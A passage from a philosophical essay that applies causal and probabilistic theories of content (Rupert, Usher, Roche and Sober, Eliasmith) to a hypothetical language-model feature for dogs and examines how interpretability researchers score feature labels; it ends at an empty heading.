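| Candidate | Occurrences | Followed by the combined state | Forward | Backward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pair in sunlight | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Pair in lamplight | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
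| Pair in shade | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Moving red object | 100 | 81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Sebastián and Artiga reply to the objection by combining the three early states into one disjunctive candidate. They grant that none of the three alone makes the later representation more probable than the object does. They didn't need to grant this, because all three have a higher forward probability than the object. The disjunction is needed only for measures that use backward probability.

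A distant cause can score higher than a nearer one if it can also produce the representation by another route. Suppose a state M represents the state "red", a certain sound accompanies every red thing, and the sound can also trigger M. A person meets 100 red things. "Red" occurs for 60 of them, and M follows 57 times. M also occurs for 20 of the other 40, because of the sound. "Red" occurs by mistake for 60 silent things that aren't red, and M follows 30 times. M then has a forward probability of 0.77 for red things, the distant cause (77 out of 100), and about 0.73 for "red", the nearer one (87 out of 120).

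Sebastián and Artiga conclude that M would now represent red things, although it is a metarepresentation. Cao asks what independent reason we would have for calling M a metarepresentation in that case. The question is fair, since Sebastián and Artiga stipulate that M is one. The exception disappears if we consider both routes at once. When "red" and the sound occur together, M follows 57 times out of 60, or 0.95. A complete set of nearer causes always scores at least as high as a distant cause, even though a single nearer cause can score lower.

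### Roche and Sober's hard problem

Roche and Sober complain that Artiga and Sebastián assert their claims about the face area without arguing for them. Roche and Sober give a proof and extend it to a large family of theories, which they call purely probabilistic and causal. Such a theory determines a belief's content using only the belief's possible causes and a set of probabilities.

Roche and Sober's proof concerns a chain in which, for example, an open gate leads to a dog in the street, the dog to a retinal pattern, and the pattern to a belief. Each stage raises the probability of the later ones and screens off the stages before it. The right content for the belief is the dog. A theory passes the distality test if, on at least one assignment of probabilities, it selects the dog over both the gate and the pattern. It passes the disjunction test if, on at least one assignment, it selects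 "dog" over both "fox at a distance" and "dog or fox at a distance". Because these tests are very weak, Roche and Sober regard failure as fatal to a theory and success as a minor victory.

| The content is the candidate with | Disjunction test | Distality test |
|---|---|---|
| A backward probability of 1 | Fails | Fails |
| A forward probability of 1 | Passes | Fails |
| A probability that the belief raises at all | Passes | Fails |
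| The highest backward probability | Fails | Passes |
| The highest forward probability | Passes | Fails |
| The largest rise in its own probability, given the belief | Passes | Fails |
| The largest rise it produces in the belief's probability | Passes | Fails |

The rises in the last two rows are differences, because ratios would only repeat the forward ranking. No rule in the table passes both tests, which Roche and Sober call the hard problem. They also join two or more of these rules with "and" or with "or", which produces another 240 theories, none of which passes both tests.

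Their proof for forward probability is a version of the averaging argument in which the pattern is either present or absent. It also shows how much the dog loses by being further away:

(rise due to the dog) / (rise due to the pattern) = [P(pattern given dog) − P(pattern)] / [1 − P(pattern)]

Each rise is the increase in the belief's probability above its overall frequency. If the pattern occurs 20% of the time overall and 80% of the time when there is a dog, the ratio of the dog's rise to the pattern's is 0.6 / 0.8, so the dog raises the belief's probability three quarters as much as the pattern does. The two rises would be equal only if dogs always produced the pattern, which Roche and Sober's conditions rule out. The proof also covers the joint reading of Usher's two conditions, because the dog fails the forward one.

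The only rule that passes the distality test is the one that selects the highest backward probability. In Roche and Sober's numerical example, the middle cause scores 0.676, the distant cause 0.637 and the nearest cause 0.632. About 37% of the tokenings occur without the nearest cause, and these are no more likely when the middle cause is present than when it is absent. The middle cause coincides with more of them only because it is more common than the nearest one (25% of occasions against 15%), which is a poor reason to select it. The rule fails the disjunction test for the same reason, since "dog or fox at a distance" covers more tokenings than "dog" does.

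Roche and Sober then try the standard correlation coefficient, which passes the disjunction test but fails the distality test. They get the same result with a rule that first uses average mutual information to choose between sets of alternatives, such as "dog or no dog" and "pattern or no pattern", and then picks one member of the winning set. The data-processing inequality implies that the alternatives about the dog cannot score higher than those about the pattern.

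Roche and Sober do find one measure that passes both tests, P(S given R)² − P(S)². In the numerical example it gives 0.393 for the middle cause, 0.377 for the nearest and 0.277 for the most distant. They admit that it looks strange and that nothing explains why one should square the probabilities rather than cube them. It also fails a stricter disjunction test, in which dogs and distant foxes must each make the belief more likely. The disjunction's score is then the sum of the two separate scores plus a positive amount, so it is always higher than either. Roche and Sober still think the general approach deserves more work, and their proofs leave room for that because the proofs cover only particular measures.

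### Exact contexts in a language model

A person's nervous system is noisy, so even the best retinal state may sometimes fail to produce the thought "dog". A language model's features are more predictable. Once training has fixed the model's weights (the numbers that determine its computations), a feature's activation at a given token depends only on the tokens received so far, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The randomness that can make replies vary between runs enters when the software draws the next token, after the model has computed its activations. The drawn token then becomes part of the next context.

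Every exact context therefore has a forward probability of either 1 or 0 for the feature F. Dogs can affect F on a given occasion only through the text, so their forward probability is an average of ones and zeros. For the passages occasioned by actual dogs, that average is 0.70, as before. A distal kind could tie with the activating contexts, at 1, only if every passage it occasioned activated F. Dogs also influenced the weights through the training text, but the weights are the same for every passage, so this influence can't make F more likely to be active on one passage than another.

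The forward rules then give unhelpful answers if the candidates are unrestricted. If the 1,000 passages that activate F are all different, each is a candidate with a score of 1. Usher's rule requires one candidate to score strictly higher than the rest, so F represents nothing. Rupert's rule for ties puts all 1,000 into the extension, so the disjunction problem returns. The complete state of the layer before F also determines whether F is active, so it ties with the passages, and comparing forward probabilities can't show whether F represents the text or the model's own earlier computations.

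Average mutual information also favours the exact context, which reaches the maximum of 0.081 bits.

These results apply to whole contexts, not necessarily to parts of them. For example, the word "dog" has a recall of 0.95, while passages about poodles have a recall of 0.98. The word is closer to the feature than the passage's topic, but it isn't a complete input state, since the words around it also affect F. So the averaging argument doesn't guarantee that a particular word or phrase will score at least as high as a particular topic or kind of animal.

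### One feature and the words of five languages

An exact context of several hundred words may never occur again, and hardly anyone would use one to label a feature. A single word is a more serious alternative to dogs as the label. Suppose the 1,000 "dog" passages of the running example are in five languages, and each contains exactly one of the words "dog", "chien", "Hund", "perro" and "cane". Each word occurs in 200 passages, and F is active in 190 of them. The counts for the other candidates stay the same.

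| Candidate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average information (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One word, such as "Hund" | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.012 |
| About dogs | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.065 |
| Occasioned by actual dogs | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.033 |
| At least one of the five words | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.072 |

Each word still has higher recall than the passages about dogs, so spreading F's activations over five languages makes no difference to a forward rule. The passages have a much higher F1 than any single word, because no word accounts for more than a fifth of F's activations. Even actual dogs, the only distal kind in the table, have nearly twice the F1 of any word, and they share more average information with F than any word does.

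The union of the five words beats the passages about dogs on both F1 and recall. For F1 and average information, the distality problem therefore depends on whether disjunctions may compete. The union wins if they may, and otherwise the passages about dogs win. The winning description would then still be of text rather than animals, but actual dogs would at least score higher than every individual word.

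This doesn't conflict with Roche and Sober's proofs, because a single word doesn't meet their conditions. If a passage about a dog doesn't contain "Hund", it may well contain "chien", so the absence of "Hund" doesn't screen off dogs from the feature.

In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, Roche and Sober discuss a similar example from Dretske. A fly can cause many different retinal states in a frog, and each can trigger the same neural state. Dretske pointed out that the neural state may then indicate that there is a fly without indicating which retinal state occurred. But as he recognised, it does indicate that one of them occurred, so he had to add a further principle and later turned to the function of the neural state.

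Roche and Sober instead ask which hypothesis about the cause of the neural state would best predict new data. They use the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a model by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a model on which flies cause the state has one parameter and gives the data a probability of 0.1, for a score of −3.3. A model with ten retinal states and a separate parameter for each might give the data a probability of 0.9, for a score of −10.1. The fly model scores higher because it has fewer parameters.

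Dogs don't have the same advantage over the five words. Roche and Sober note that if all ten retinal states raise the probability of the neural state by the same amount, one parameter is enough for all of them. The retinal model then scores −1.1 and wins. The five words also need only one parameter, since each activates F at the same rate. Even with a separate parameter for each, the words would win, because they fit the 100,000 passages better than "about dogs" does by nearly 490 points on Akaike's scale, and the penalty for the four extra parameters is only 4. The advantage in fit grows with the amount of data, while the penalty stays the same. Roche and Sober also offer the method only as a way to weigh evidence about content, not as an account of what gives a state its content.

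It may not be clear which candidates are disjunctions. Roche and Sober observe that it sounds odd to say that a frog believes "that's a fly or a pellet", but not to say that it believes "that's a small dark object", even if flies and pellets are the only small dark objects around. Similarly, "a word for dogs" covers "dog", "chien", "Hund", "perro" and "cane" without using "or". But this description groups the words by what they mean, which a theory meant to explain meaning can't take for granted. Described only as strings of letters, the five words have nothing obvious in common that would make them a single candidate.

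## Attempts to exclude the nearer causes

A nearer cause can replace dogs as the referent of F only if the theory allows it as a candidate. Rupert allows only natural kinds. Usher's backward condition might rule out the text on which a feature is active. Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, excludes causes inside the representing system, and other philosophers choose between causes by asking what a representation is for. A good restriction would rule out token patterns as referents of F without ruling out things that other representations do refer to.

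### Photons, neural states and natural kinds

Artiga and Sebastián pose a dilemma for Rupert. Light and states of early vision come between a dog and the thought "dog" in the causal chain. If photons or such neural states are natural kinds, they remain candidates for what the thought refers to, and the distality problem is unsolved. If they are not, Rupert's theory implies that no mental state refers to them, although some do, such as a physicist's thoughts about photons. Artiga and Sebastián expect him to face the first difficulty, because he counts as natural any kind that is useful in a successful non-intentional science.

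The kind "photon" is a weak rival to dogs, even though physicists find it useful. Light helps cause nearly every thought a sighted person has about what she sees, so photons, like hearts, have a very low success rate for "dog". The serious rival is the particular pattern of light that dogs reflect, and physicists probably have no more use for that pattern than for the class of objects that have broken windscreens.

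Neural states are harder for Rupert to dismiss, because he mentions neurophysiology among the sciences that could supply natural kinds. If neuroscientists found a type of activity in early vision that occurred in response to dogs and almost nothing else, it would plausibly count as a kind in their science, and it would probably have a higher success rate than dogs.

The other half of the dilemma is less serious. A physicist has intentions about how to use her term for photons, so BT1 doesn't apply to it, and Rupert can apply his later principles to it instead. This reply doesn't work for a primitive representation of a neural state, or for a network feature with no intentions behind it.

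### Words, strings and tokenizer units

The intermediate causes of F are pieces of text, which we can describe in several ways. Linguists study words, but they often tell words apart by meaning. For example, the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money are two words with the same spelling. If meaning is part of what makes something the word "dog", Rupert can't admit that word as a kind, because his kinds have to come from sciences that don't appeal to meaning.

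We can describe the string "dog" without mentioning meaning, as three letters in a certain order, but the windscreen example shows that the string must also figure in useful generalisations. It does figure in some, such as how often it occurs and which strings tend to follow it. These resemble the generalisations about single species that Rupert is willing to accept even if they aren't laws of nature. However, "barked" often follows "dog" only because of what people use the two strings to mean. A written word is also an artefact, and Rupert contrasts artefacts with natural kinds when he cites evidence that children of four or five treat terms for the two differently.

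A tokenizer unit is an entry in the fixed list of pieces that a model's software divides text into. The software replaces each piece with a number, and engineers can't describe the model's computations without these units. The units may therefore be better candidates than words for kinds in a non-intentional science, if computer engineering is such a science. But another model may divide the same text differently, or have separate units for "dog" and "Dog", so these would be kinds only in the science of one machine.

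Passages about dogs are easier to classify. Being about something is an intentional property, so Rupert has to exclude these passages, even though they are what many researchers would mean by the label "dogs".

| Candidate | Is it a natural kind for Rupert? | Success rate for F |
|---|---|---:|
| The string "my dog" | Doubtful | 1.00 |
| The string "dog" | Doubtful | 0.95 |
| Passages about dogs | No | 0.90 |
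| Dogs | Yes | 0.70 |
| People | Yes | 0.01 |

The table includes people because, if a human being wrote every passage, people helped to cause every activation of every feature. Their success rate is therefore F's overall frequency. If strings are natural kinds, dogs do not have the highest success rate among the candidates. Otherwise dogs have the highest rate by a wide margin, unless a narrower natural kind has a higher one. The success rates are the same in both cases, so the answer depends entirely on which kinds are candidates.

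Excluding strings creates a problem because some features seem to respond to text as text. Suppose a feature is active in all and only the 2,000 passages that contain a semicolon. Whales led people to write 500 passages, and 40 of these contain a semicolon because marine biologists happen to use them often. The success rate of whales for the semicolon feature is 0.08, four times the feature's overall frequency. If no other natural kind does better, BT1 implies that the feature refers to whales.

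Rupert would reply that BT1 covers only natural kind terms, and that the semicolon feature isn't one. But then we need to know whether F is a natural kind term before we can apply BT1 to it, and this is hard to separate from whether F refers to dogs or to strings. Rupert acknowledges that explaining how a term becomes a natural kind term would be a considerable project, which he had begun in a separate paper.

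### Whether dogs cause the activations

The success rate of 0.70 is based on the assumption that a particular dog caused F to be active in each of 560 passages. F is also active in 440 passages that were not prompted by any particular dog. Such passages might be the majority in a real collection, which includes encyclopedia entries, advertisements, jokes and stories.

That alone would not lower the success rate. Adding 10,000 fairy tales about talking dogs would leave it at 560 out of 800, because a passage that no dog caused is in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

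Rupert's counterfactual test creates a greater difficulty. Suppose a columnist has to write about a dog every week, and this week she chooses her neighbour's terrier. Without the terrier she would have written about a spaniel, and F would have been active anyway. By Rupert's test, the terrier did not cause F to be active, but it did cause a feature for terriers to be active, so the passage still counts in the denominator. If this is true of 160 of the 560 passages, the success rate of dogs falls to 400 out of 800, or 0.50.

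Rupert's test also allows a group to be a cause, which might help with the encyclopedia entry. No particular dog was necessary for the entry, but nobody would have written it if there had never been any dogs. According to the test, a group caused a term if the term would not have occurred had "any member" of the group not affected the subject. If this means that each member was necessary, the group of all dogs fails the test.

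If it means that the members were necessary together, dogs caused F to be active in all 1,000 passages, because without dogs there would be no word for them. The success rate then depends on what else would have been different without dogs. If 2,000 passages activate at least one feature that would not have existed, the success rate is 0.50. But people have hunted and herded with dogs for thousands of years, and without them history might have gone so differently that nobody would have written any of the 100,000 passages. In that case dogs contributed to every activation of every feature, like the heart in Rupert's example, and their success rate is 0.01.

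### Whether a feature is a term

BT1 applies to atomic terms in a language of thought. Rupert requires that scientists be able to identify these terms without saying what the terms mean, and suggests that the mathematics of dynamical systems might let them do so for brains. F meets this requirement because a few thousand numbers can specify a direction in a model's activations.

It is less clear that F is atomic. A larger sparse autoencoder might replace F with separate directions for pets, working dogs and hot dogs. Whether F is a single term or a combination of several would then depend partly on the size of the autoencoder the researcher chose.

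Rupert allows a term to occur unconsciously, as long as it has some psychological effect. The effect can be as slight as priming, in which one thought makes a related thought come more easily. By analogy, an activation of F should count as a tokening if it affects what the model computes next. A direction that helps researchers reconstruct the activations but doesn't affect the model's output should not count.

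An inner state may lack an extension even if it has effects. Rupert discusses an example from David Marr's theory of vision, in which the brain locates the edge of an object by detecting where a signal from retinal cells crosses zero. He leaves open whether the states that do this have extensions, since that depends on what a good psychological explanation requires.

If the same standard applies to F, the question is whether saying that F refers to dogs explains the model's behaviour better than listing the texts that activate it. The texts are enough in principle, since they determine whether F is active. Retinal patterns might likewise be enough to explain much of what people do when they see dogs, but psychologists still explain that behaviour by referring to dogs. The better explanation has to be simple enough to use and has to predict new cases.

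### Disqualifying the word with a better detector

Under Usher's backward condition, only the most reliable sign of a thing can represent it, so a better detector of the word "dog" might rule out the word as what the invented feature F represents. The following argument is inferred from his two conditions applied to F, not taken from his papers.

Suppose the model has a feature W that is active in exactly the 1,000 passages containing the word "dog". The probability of the word is 1.00 when W is active and 0.95 when F is active, so F does not represent the word. Detectors like W are easy to find, because a language model's first step assigns each tokenizer unit its own list of numbers and so contains a perfect detector for every unit.

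Disqualifying the word does not make F represent dogs, because the forward condition compares dogs with every other candidate, including those that F cannot represent. The word still produces F with a probability of 0.95, against 0.70 for actual dogs, so dogs fail the forward condition. The word fails the backward condition, so F represents neither.

We could change the order of the comparisons, first removing every candidate for which another feature is at least as good a sign as F, and then comparing the forward probabilities of the rest. But suppose the model also has a feature for complaints about barking, which is active in 40 passages, 38 of them caused by actual dogs. The first step would then remove dogs, so F could not refer to them.

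| Candidate | Backward probability for F | Backward probability for a rival feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Containing "my dog" | 0.20 | 1.00 (phrase feature) |
| About poodles | 0.049 | 1.00 (poodle feature) |
| Containing the word "dog" | 0.95 | 1.00 (W) |
| About dogs | 0.90 | 1.00 (poodle feature) |
| Occasioned by actual dogs | 0.56 | 0.95 (barking feature) |
| About mammals | 0.90 | 1.00 (poodle feature) |
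| All passages | 1.00 | 1.00 (every feature) |

The first step removes all seven candidates, so F has no content. The same is likely to happen to other broad features, because narrow features tend to have higher backward probabilities. For almost any candidate, a network with thousands of features is likely to contain a narrow feature that is a surer sign of it than a broad feature is.

The filter also excludes some words that features do seem to represent. Suppose a late-layer feature is active whenever the word "dog" occurs, and 99% of its activations fall on that word. It would be natural to say that the feature represents the word, but it fails the backward condition because the model's first step contains a perfect detector for "dog".

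### Eliasmith's exclusion of the system's own computations

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, starts from the idea, close to Usher's, that a representation refers to the set of causes on which it depends most strongly across all the conditions in which a stimulus may occur. He calls this the statistical dependence hypothesis and suggests measuring the dependence by mutual information.

A thing counts as a cause in this theory only if it exchanges energy with the representation. Suppose two people look at the same cat and their brains respond in the same way. The state of each brain may be more closely correlated with the state of the other than with the cat. But neither brain transfers energy to the other, so each state refers to the cat.

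The restriction to causes does not solve the distality problem, because a brain state probably depends most strongly on the other brain states that produce it. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, calls this result a kind of solipsism, since a brain would then represent only itself. He therefore adds that a referent must not fall under the computational description, which is the theory of how neurons encode and transform signals.

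One of his examples is a group of neurons that controls the horizontal position of the eye. The neurons calculate this position from a command that sets the eye's velocity. They cannot refer to the command, because a computation connects them to it, but they can refer to the eye's position, because it lies outside the nervous system.

The eye moves after the neurons have fired, so the representation causes its referent. Eliasmith allows energy to pass in either direction between the two, whereas Rupert and Usher consider only things that cause the representation. On Eliasmith's account, a feature that is active just before a language model writes "dog" could therefore refer to the word the model is about to write.

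Artiga and Sebastián object that the new rule is circular. Many people think computations are operations on representations. If so, we can't know whether two brain states are computationally related until we know whether they are representations and how their contents are connected, which is what the theory is supposed to determine.

Eliasmith can reply that neuroscientists can identify neurons and describe how they respond without knowing what the neurons represent. But his account of neural computation also uses decoders, which are rules for recovering a quantity from the activity of neurons. The same activity may let one recover both an object's position and the square of its position. Eliasmith says that the neurons represent position, because scientists use position as a category and have no such use for its square. In choosing position, he already makes a claim about content, so the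 objection has some force for brains.

It is weaker for a language model, because engineers can write down every operation that leads from the input to F without saying what any number represents.

Artiga and Sebastián also object that the rule excludes too much, because some neural states represent other states of the brain or the body. The objection is only partly right about the body, because the positions of the eyes and arms lie outside the nervous system, so the rule allows neurons to represent them.

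States of the brain are more difficult. In his dissertation, Eliasmith describes someone who watches a live scan of her own brain and thinks about a neural state shown on the screen. He says her thought can refer to that state because no computation inside her brain explains the correlation between them. The dissertation's rule therefore excludes only causes whose correlation with the representation has a computational explanation. His 2005 version leaves out this qualification and seems to exclude the neural state on the screen too. Both versions exclude the ordinary case in which one part of the brain monitors another directly.

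For F, the rule removes every earlier layer of the model. This is progress, since the complete state of the layer before F had tied with the exact contexts that activate F. It is less clear whether the rule also removes the text. If the text lies outside the computational description, the exact contexts are still the best candidate. But a computer program also converts text into tokenizer units, so we could extend the description to include the text.

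Doing so would remove all the token patterns but still wouldn't select dogs. Somebody typed the passages, and the record of her keystrokes determines the text just as the text determines F, so the keystrokes also share the maximum of 0.081 bits with F. If we excluded the keystrokes too, the next obvious cause would be the writers' thoughts. Suppose that only the writers of the 1,000 passages about dogs were thinking of dogs. Their thoughts of dogs would share 0.065 bits with F, about twice the 0.033 bits that actual dogs share with it. Artiga and Sebastián make the corresponding objection about perception, that excluding neural states still leaves photons and things that merely look like the object.

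### Eliasmith's reasons for choosing the dog over the light

Eliasmith considers the objection about photons himself. He first replies that a person's "dog" state hardly depends on any particular photon. The retina absorbs each photon almost at once, but the neurons go on firing. A better rival would be the whole set of photons that reach the retina after bouncing off the dog. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the "dog" state depends on this set as much as on the dog, and he gives three reasons for still choosing the dog:

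- The dog is the simpler choice. It is hard even to specify the set of photons without mentioning the dog.
- People also hear, smell and touch dogs. The rival would have to include sound waves and molecules as well as light, and the dog is the common source of them all.
- A "dog" state leads people to ascribe properties such as being vicious, which make sense for dogs but not for photons.

These are good reasons if the dog and the light tie in the statistical comparison. But the set of all possible light patterns may share more information with the "dog" state than dogs do. If dogs affect the state only through light, the data-processing inequality implies that dogs cannot share more than the light patterns do. The three reasons would then have to take priority over the statistical comparison, so the referent would depend on simplicity and use.

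When applied to F, these arguments don't all favour dogs over the string "dog". The string is simpler to specify than the animals, at least for someone with a computer. The argument from several senses has a rough parallel in the words "dog", "chien", "Hund", "perro" and "cane", but no particular dog is the source of all the passages that contain them. The model's use of F gives dogs more support. If F makes the model more likely to continue a passage with "barked" or "bit the postman", its effects fit an animal better than a string, though some would fit the string if F also helps the model to answer that "dog" has three letters.

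Eliasmith does not consider a long causal chain an obstacle. When someone describes a moon rock she has touched, he says, the listener comes into causal contact with the rock, because a chain of energy transfers runs from the rock through the speaker. On this view, a vet's notes about a dog put a language model in causal contact with the dog. Dogs are therefore a candidate for a feature's extension, but so are the writer and the text, which are on the same chain.

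### Functions from evolution and training

A smoke alarm responds most closely to particles in its sensing chamber, but its purpose is to warn of fires. Artiga and Sebastián suggest that a representation might similarly have the function of representing a distant thing even if it correlates better with a nearer one. They add that somebody would still have to define this kind of function and show that it selects a cause at the right distance.

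They also conclude that if representations correlate best with nearer causes but refer to more distant ones, the correlations can hardly explain the reference. Function would explain it, with very little contribution from information. This conclusion threatens theories like Rupert's and Usher's.

Function might also explain why a state represents anything at all. Artiga and Sebastián object that comparing probabilities explains, at best, why a state represents one thing rather than another. Almost everything carries information about its causes, as a puddle does about rain, but hardly anyone thinks a puddle represents rain. The mutual information between dogs and F therefore does not establish that F is a representation.

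Usher also objects that theories that explain content by evolutionary function have not explained learned concepts such as "football", or concepts of things that may not exist, such as angels. He adds that these theories sometimes imply errors where there seem to be none. He cites the claim that a male hoverfly misrepresents a female if he chases her and she turns out to be infertile.

He also reports Fodor's argument that if nearly all the small dark moving things around a frog are flies, natural selection will have the same history whether we describe the frog's prey as flies or as dark moving dots. A defender can reply that flies helped frogs survive because they were nourishing, not because they were dark and moving. But then the relevant property is being food, which is Usher's earlier point against such theories.

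He aims these objections at what Karen Neander calls the "High-Church" version of the theory. He does not argue against a more modest version that covers only simple innate abilities, such as detecting the direction of motion.

A language model's features are shaped by training rather than natural selection. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in a text. Each adjustment depends on the text and the current weights. If the same text had come about by chance in a world without dogs, the same training would have produced the same feature F. Training itself therefore gives F no function that picks out dogs rather than patterns in the text.

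Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds a similar gap in Dretske's later theory, on which learning gives an inner state its function. Suppose the state that controls a bird's pecking correlates to some degree with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark moving specks. Reinforcement learning responds only to how well each of these correlates with reward. Since they all correlate with it, learning doesn't determine which one the state represents.

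A defender of learned function could argue that dogs are part of the reason the model has F. "Leash" often follows "dog" in the training text because people walk dogs on leashes, and F was useful for predicting such words. This is true, but people and their writing habits are also part of the reason. The comparison with frogs does not help either. That argument moves from dots to food because food helped the frog survive. F was preserved during training because it helped predict text, so the corresponding argument would make F represent something about text. Heemskerk's theory has the same difficulty if the capacity that F helps to explain is the prediction of words.

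Buckner uses learning differently. On his theory, a representation's content is whatever the learner tends to represent more reliably over time as it corrects its failed predictions. A representation can therefore often be wrong now, as long as the learner's own corrections are making it more reliable.

We could apply this theory to F by examining the model at several points during training. Suppose that early on F is active in 99% of the passages containing the word "dog" and in 80% of the passages about dogs. By the end, the figures are 95% and 90%, because the model has learned to ignore hot dogs and to recognise terriers. F has become better at detecting the topic and worse at detecting the word, so Buckner's theory would favour the label "about dogs" over "contains the word 'dog'".

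Buckner intends his theory for whole agents that act, observe the results and revise their expectations. A language model in training corrects its predictions only against more text. If its representation of actual dogs also improves, that is because the text describes dogs accurately. A model trained on a large body of fiction could improve just as steadily at representing dragons.

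## How interpretability researchers score the labels of features

Researchers who test a label for a real feature can't draw up a complete table like the one for F, because nobody knows how many passages in a large body of text are about dogs. They estimate precision, recall or a combination of the two from a sample, usually with a language model as the judge. The score depends on which passages they sample, and on whether they compare several labels for one feature or several features for one label.

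### From activating passages to a label

Researchers usually run a network over a large body of text and record where each feature is active. They then give some of the activating passages to a second model, the explainer, which writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Finally, they test this label on further passages, often with a third model as the scorer.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations over ten million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and the strength of each activation listed. One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer labelled it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating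 a return or reversal.

The choice of the 40 passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest activations, the explainer wrote concise labels that fitted those passages well but weaker activations badly. When they sampled the whole range of strengths, the labels covered more activations but were sometimes too vague to be useful. Rupert and Usher compare every eligible candidate, whereas this procedure tests only the one the explainer proposed.

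### Simulation scoring

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely used score, for explanations of neurons, the network's individual units. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and wrote an explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be at each token of test passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesswork. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

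Most passages don't activate a given neuron, so a small random sample would contain few activations. Bills and colleagues therefore combined passages that activate the neuron very strongly with passages drawn at random. This saves money but favours broad labels. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a simulator that marks the word "stop" wherever it occurs. This prediction is too broad if the neuron responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, but it can still correlate highly with the neuron's activations because the sample contains few uses of "stop" in other contexts.

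A simulator can also score well without using the explanation. In OpenAI's published files, the passages with the strongest activations come first. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested a rule that predicts activity everywhere in the first five passages and nowhere else. On 400 neurons, the rule achieved a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen devised the rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its score, but the result shows that the order of the passages alone can produce a better score than GPT-4 achieved with the explanations.

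### Anthropic's tests of specificity

Researchers at Anthropic concentrated on precision. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call it specificity, meaning that the relevant concept is reliably present when the feature is active. In earlier work on a very small model, the same team chose features that corresponded to definite sets of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They calculated how likely those tokens were, relative to the rest of the vocabulary, when the feature was active. This method doesn't work for a feature such as "discussions of neuroscience", because no list of tokens defines the topic.

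Interpretability researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a feature's label fitted the text at each activation. A rating of 0 meant the label was irrelevant to the whole context, and a 3 meant it cleanly described the activating text. The researchers used about 1,000 activations for each of four features and plotted the ratings against activation strength.

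One of these features has the label "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues report that its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while the weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the label gives a false sense of security, because most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. If so, the label has high precision for strong activations but low precision overall.

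Someone who prefers the narrow label could reply that weak activations matter less, since a sparse autoencoder multiplies each direction by its activation strength when it rebuilds the network's state. This is a reasonable point about the feature's importance, but Rupert's and Usher's formulas don't include activation strength. They treat a representation as either occurring or not, so to apply them we have to choose a threshold. "F is active" and "F is strongly active" may then have different extensions.

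The converse of specificity is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present, which researchers call sensitivity, a form of recall. Templeton and colleagues set out to establish specificity and influence on the model's behaviour for each of the four features, but not sensitivity. Ratings of activating passages cannot measure sensitivity because they leave out every passage where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

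### Detection scoring and balanced samples

Paulo and colleagues argue that a good label should work as a test that separates activating passages from the rest. In detection scoring, the scorer is given the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. They tested each of more than 500 features on 100 non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, with ten from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. Detection costs less than a fifth as much as simulation, and its scores correlated with human ratings about as well (0.59, compared with 0.60 for simulation).

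*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a similar automated test of labels. In *DECODE* (2026), people judge the labels instead. Users look for a pattern in the activating passages before they see any label, then mark the feature as well explained only if the label matches all of these passages and distinguishes them from the non-activating ones.

Using equal numbers of active and inactive passages has a large effect on the score. F is active in only 1% of the 100,000 passages, so a detection test with 100 passages of each sort makes activations 50 times as common as in the full set. The table gives the average results for a scorer that always identifies correctly which passages fit each label. The last column gives the share of correct answers, also called the balanced accuracy.

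| Label | Active passages that fit | Inactive passages that fit | Detection score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contains "my dog" | 20% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Contains the word "dog" | 95% | 0.05% | 0.97 |
| About dogs | 90% | 0.1% | 0.95 |
| About mammals | 90% | 4.1% | 0.93 |
| Any passage | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

In the test, the label "about mammals" scores almost as well as "about dogs", with an F1 of 0.93 compared with 0.95. Its F1 in the whole collection is 0.30. The score rises because the test contains about four inactive passages about mammals and 90 active ones, which raises the label's recall from 0.18 in the whole collection to about 0.96.

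Choosing the inactive passages more carefully helps to correct this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that uses up to 50 activating passages from across the range of activation strengths, 50 random inactive passages, and up to 50 harder inactive passages, on which a feature with a similar direction is active. For F, those similar features might respond to cats and horses. If half the inactive passages in the detection test were about other mammals, the score for "about mammals" would fall to about 0.69, while the score for "about dogs" would stay at 0.95.

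Sampling only strong activations can reverse the ranking of the labels. Suppose F's 100 strongest activations all occur in passages that contain "my dog". The label "my dog" would then get a perfect score on a test with these passages and 100 random inactive ones, compared with 0.60 on the full range of activations. Keeping only the strongest activations hides the failures of a label that is too narrow, just as balancing the sample hides the failures of one that is too broad.

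### Checking the scores themselves

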